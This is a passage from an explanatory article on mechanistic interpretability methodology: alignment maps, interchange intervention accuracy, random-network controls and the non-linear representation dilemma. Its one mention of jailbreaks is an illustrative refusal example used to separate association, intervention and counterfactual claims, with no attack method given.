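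The two smallest models failed to learn the task even when fully trained. Sutter and colleagues could still align the algorithm with them, but with lower scores than for the untrained versions. The researchers suggest that late in training the activations of such small models concentrate in a few directions, which makes the information harder for a map to extract.

The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout training and even before it began. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training. Scores for rotations rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only once it was fully trained. So training does make the variable easier to isolate, and alignment maps can measure that change.

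Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that rotations are a more trustworthy test than complex maps, but they say they can't justify it formally, and they point out that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Researchers who allow only rotations may miss variables that the model stores in another way, but allowing any map would let them confirm any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers faced the same trade-off with probes, where a flexible classifier could learn random word tags almost as well as real ones, and they never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

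### Random networks as a control

The untrained Pythia models are the kind of control that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

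The proposed check for neural networks works as follows:

1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
2. Run the whole analysis on the trained network and record the score.
3. Run the same analysis on a number of random versions of the network, say 100, searching for the best explanation afresh each time.
4. Count how many random versions score at least as high, add 1, and divide by the number of versions plus 1.

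The result is a p-value. If none of 100 random versions matches the trained network, it is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper demonstrates the check on probes rather than patches. In BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive or negative easily beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random copies of the model at any layer. For parts of speech, it could distinguish them only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

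Researchers can randomise different parts of a model to answer different questions. In a third experiment, the random copies of Pythia-160M kept their trained embeddings, so the comparison measured what the later layers add. A probe on the embeddings explained about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. If researchers had compared the trained model only with guessing, they would have credited its layers with geographic information that was already in the embeddings.

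The non-linear maps in the IOI experiment fail this check. If a method scores 100% on a random model, a score of 100% on a trained model is no evidence that the trained model uses the algorithm. It isn't evidence against the algorithm either, since the trained model might well use it.

A random control also can't be used to choose between rival explanations of the same trained network. In the network with two copies of X, the circuits "A alone" and "B alone" would both beat most random networks, which wouldn't reproduce X. The control only rules out explanations that are too easy to find.

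### Which maps should count

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues reply to the theorem. They see it as a stronger version of the objection, which Hilary Putnam and John Searle made famous, that too many physical systems would count as running a given program. The theorem shows that requiring a match under interventions does not answer this objection if any map is allowed.

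Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a chosen class of maps, and are willing to accept even the broadest class, which includes the strange maps, as a minimal notion. Even a strange map gives an experimenter control over the network, because it specifies which activation to insert for every change to the algorithm. They object to such maps because a true claim of implementation can still be a bad explanation.

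For them, a good explanation predicts what a system will do in untested situations. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both don't. If the child does this by judging each pair and then comparing the judgments, the child should also be able to do it with a pair of arrows. An explanation built from a list of the cases already seen would predict nothing about arrows. When the aim is to predict new behaviour, they write, "not just any mapping from system to algorithm will do".

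This gives them a modest reason to prefer rotations and other linear maps. Later parts of a network can easily use information that is available linearly, so a linear map is more likely to find variables in the form the network uses. Such a map should also keep working on new inputs. They cite later work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

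They expect the right kind of map to depend on the system and task, and don't claim that it is always linear. Some small recurrent networks, for example, store a sequence by using a vector's direction for the symbol and its length for the symbol's position, which a rotation can't separate. But they knew of no variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model.

The evidence partly supports this reply. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on IOI sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, IIA was low. A map that had captured how the model represents the name pattern should have worked with any names. But the non-linear maps did generalise to new sentences similar to their training sentences, so an ordinary held-out test set would not have revealed the problem. To detect it, researchers need to change something that the algorithm treats as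 irrelevant, such as the names, the wording or the currency.

Geiger and colleagues also say that the strange maps were strikingly difficult to learn, even with multi-layered reversible networks. This is true of one algorithm, in which the small network copies its first object and uses it later. For that algorithm, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited capacity. For the other algorithms, training found nearly perfect maps, so the difficulty of learning them does little to limit how many explanations fit.

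### Testing the scores themselves

If a high IIA can be misleading, researchers need to know which scores to trust. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested more than thirty scores on ten simulated systems with known correct explanations. The systems include a gas, predators and prey, a 1970s microprocessor and a transformer compiled from a short program. For each system, they wrote down the correct high-level explanation and made broken versions of the system or the explanation. A good score should accept the correct explanation and reject the broken versions.

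Scores based on matching outputs, or on how much information two systems share, did not reliably separate the two. Scores based on interventions did best, but in six further experiments, each with a subtle planted error, IIA detected only two of the errors.

IIA compares only final outputs, so it can miss an intermediate variable that behaves wrongly. It also doesn't test the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. Méloux and colleagues propose the Causal Abstraction Error, a score that can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs and that randomly disturbs the omitted parts. If those parts are irrelevant, as the explanation implies, disturbing them should change nothing. This score detected all six errors, while versions without the disturbances missed two.

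In one experiment, the disturbances also made a correct explanation look worse, because they occasionally pushed the system into states it would not normally reach.

For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a broken explanation. Rare errors take more interventions to find. If an explanation fails on 1% of interventions, an experimenter needs about 300 random ones for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. This number depends on the failure rate, not on the size of the network.

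The new score doesn't resolve the dilemma about maps. It applies to a particular combination of system, explanation and map, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still make a map complex enough to pass. They built the benchmark's correct maps by hand, but a researcher studying a language model usually has to search for one.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Much of the confusion about uniqueness comes from treating different questions as one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use Judea Pearl's "causal ladder" to separate these questions. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests, though jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals) sometimes work.

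| Question | Refusal example | What the evidence supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations occur when the model refuses? | Refusal can be decoded at this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal on the tested prompts | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
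| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, which change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have worked on this prompt | The same change would work on other prompts |

Researchers can answer the first question with a probe and the second with an average patching effect. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the estimand, the exact quantity they want to measure, and then the equivalence class, the set of explanations that their evidence can't tell apart. The equivalence class depends on which experiments a researcher can do. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't show which one is magnetised, but testing them with a magnet will.

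They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. In a language model, an experimenter can easily test a counterfactual that fully specifies an activation and its new value, by rerunning the same prompt with that change and seeing whether the model refuses. Deciding which new value corresponds to "the model recognised that the request was harmful" is much harder and requires a justified alignment map.

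Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method allowed. Typically, these claims described patching results with words such as "encodes" or "the circuit". The figure depends on how one reads such words, since most papers don't state what quantity they are estimating and many researchers use "encodes" loosely. Joshi and colleagues describe the result as a sign of unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

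### What remains of a single causal effect

Despite these results, the effect of a particular patch has one correct value once the experimenter has fixed the model, the prompts, the component, the direction of patching and the metric. An average over prompts has some sampling error, which shrinks with more prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise distinguishes a component's indirect effect, which is identifiable, from the claim that the component is the *locus* of a mechanism, which is not.

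Denoising and noising name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small, for instance, have very different effects, but both measurements are correct, and finding another faithful circuit for IOI would not change either one. Researchers can use them to predict the result of the same intervention on similar prompts without deciding which circuit is right.

The same is true when a trained map determines what to patch. In the adding network, inserting the activation assigned to (459, 123) makes the network output 12, and an experimenter could use this to control the network. But the experiment gives no reason to call the inserted activation "x + y", because a different map would have supported "y + z" equally well.
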